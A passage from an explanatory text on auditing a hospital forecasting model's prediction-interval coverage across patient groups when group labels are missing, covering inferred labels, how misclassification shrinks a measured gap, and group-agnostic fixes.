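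It can also guess each patient's group. US regulators have estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses in order to check lenders. Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose true coverage is 95 percent in A and 74 percent in B, and the guesses are wrong for 5 percent of the patients labeled A and 30 percent of those labeled B:

- Measured coverage in A: 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 74 ≈ 94 percent.
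- Measured coverage in B: 0.70 × 74 + 0.30 × 95 ≈ 80 percent.

The audit would find a gap of 14 points instead of 21. If the hospital knows the two error rates, it can solve these equations for the true figures. This works only if wrongly labeled patients are as easy to forecast as others in their true group. Guesses are also a poor basis for individual intervals, because they would give some patients the wrong group's threshold and might still count as using race.

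The last option is to improve the intervals without using group data, by letting their width depend on medical features that predict large errors, such as the severity score at admission. If these features explain why B is harder to forecast, coverage in B will rise, but the hospital cannot confirm this without group data. The hospital could also use much wider 99 percent intervals for everyone. These would guarantee 90 percent coverage even in unrecorded groups, but only in those that make up at least a tenth of all patients.
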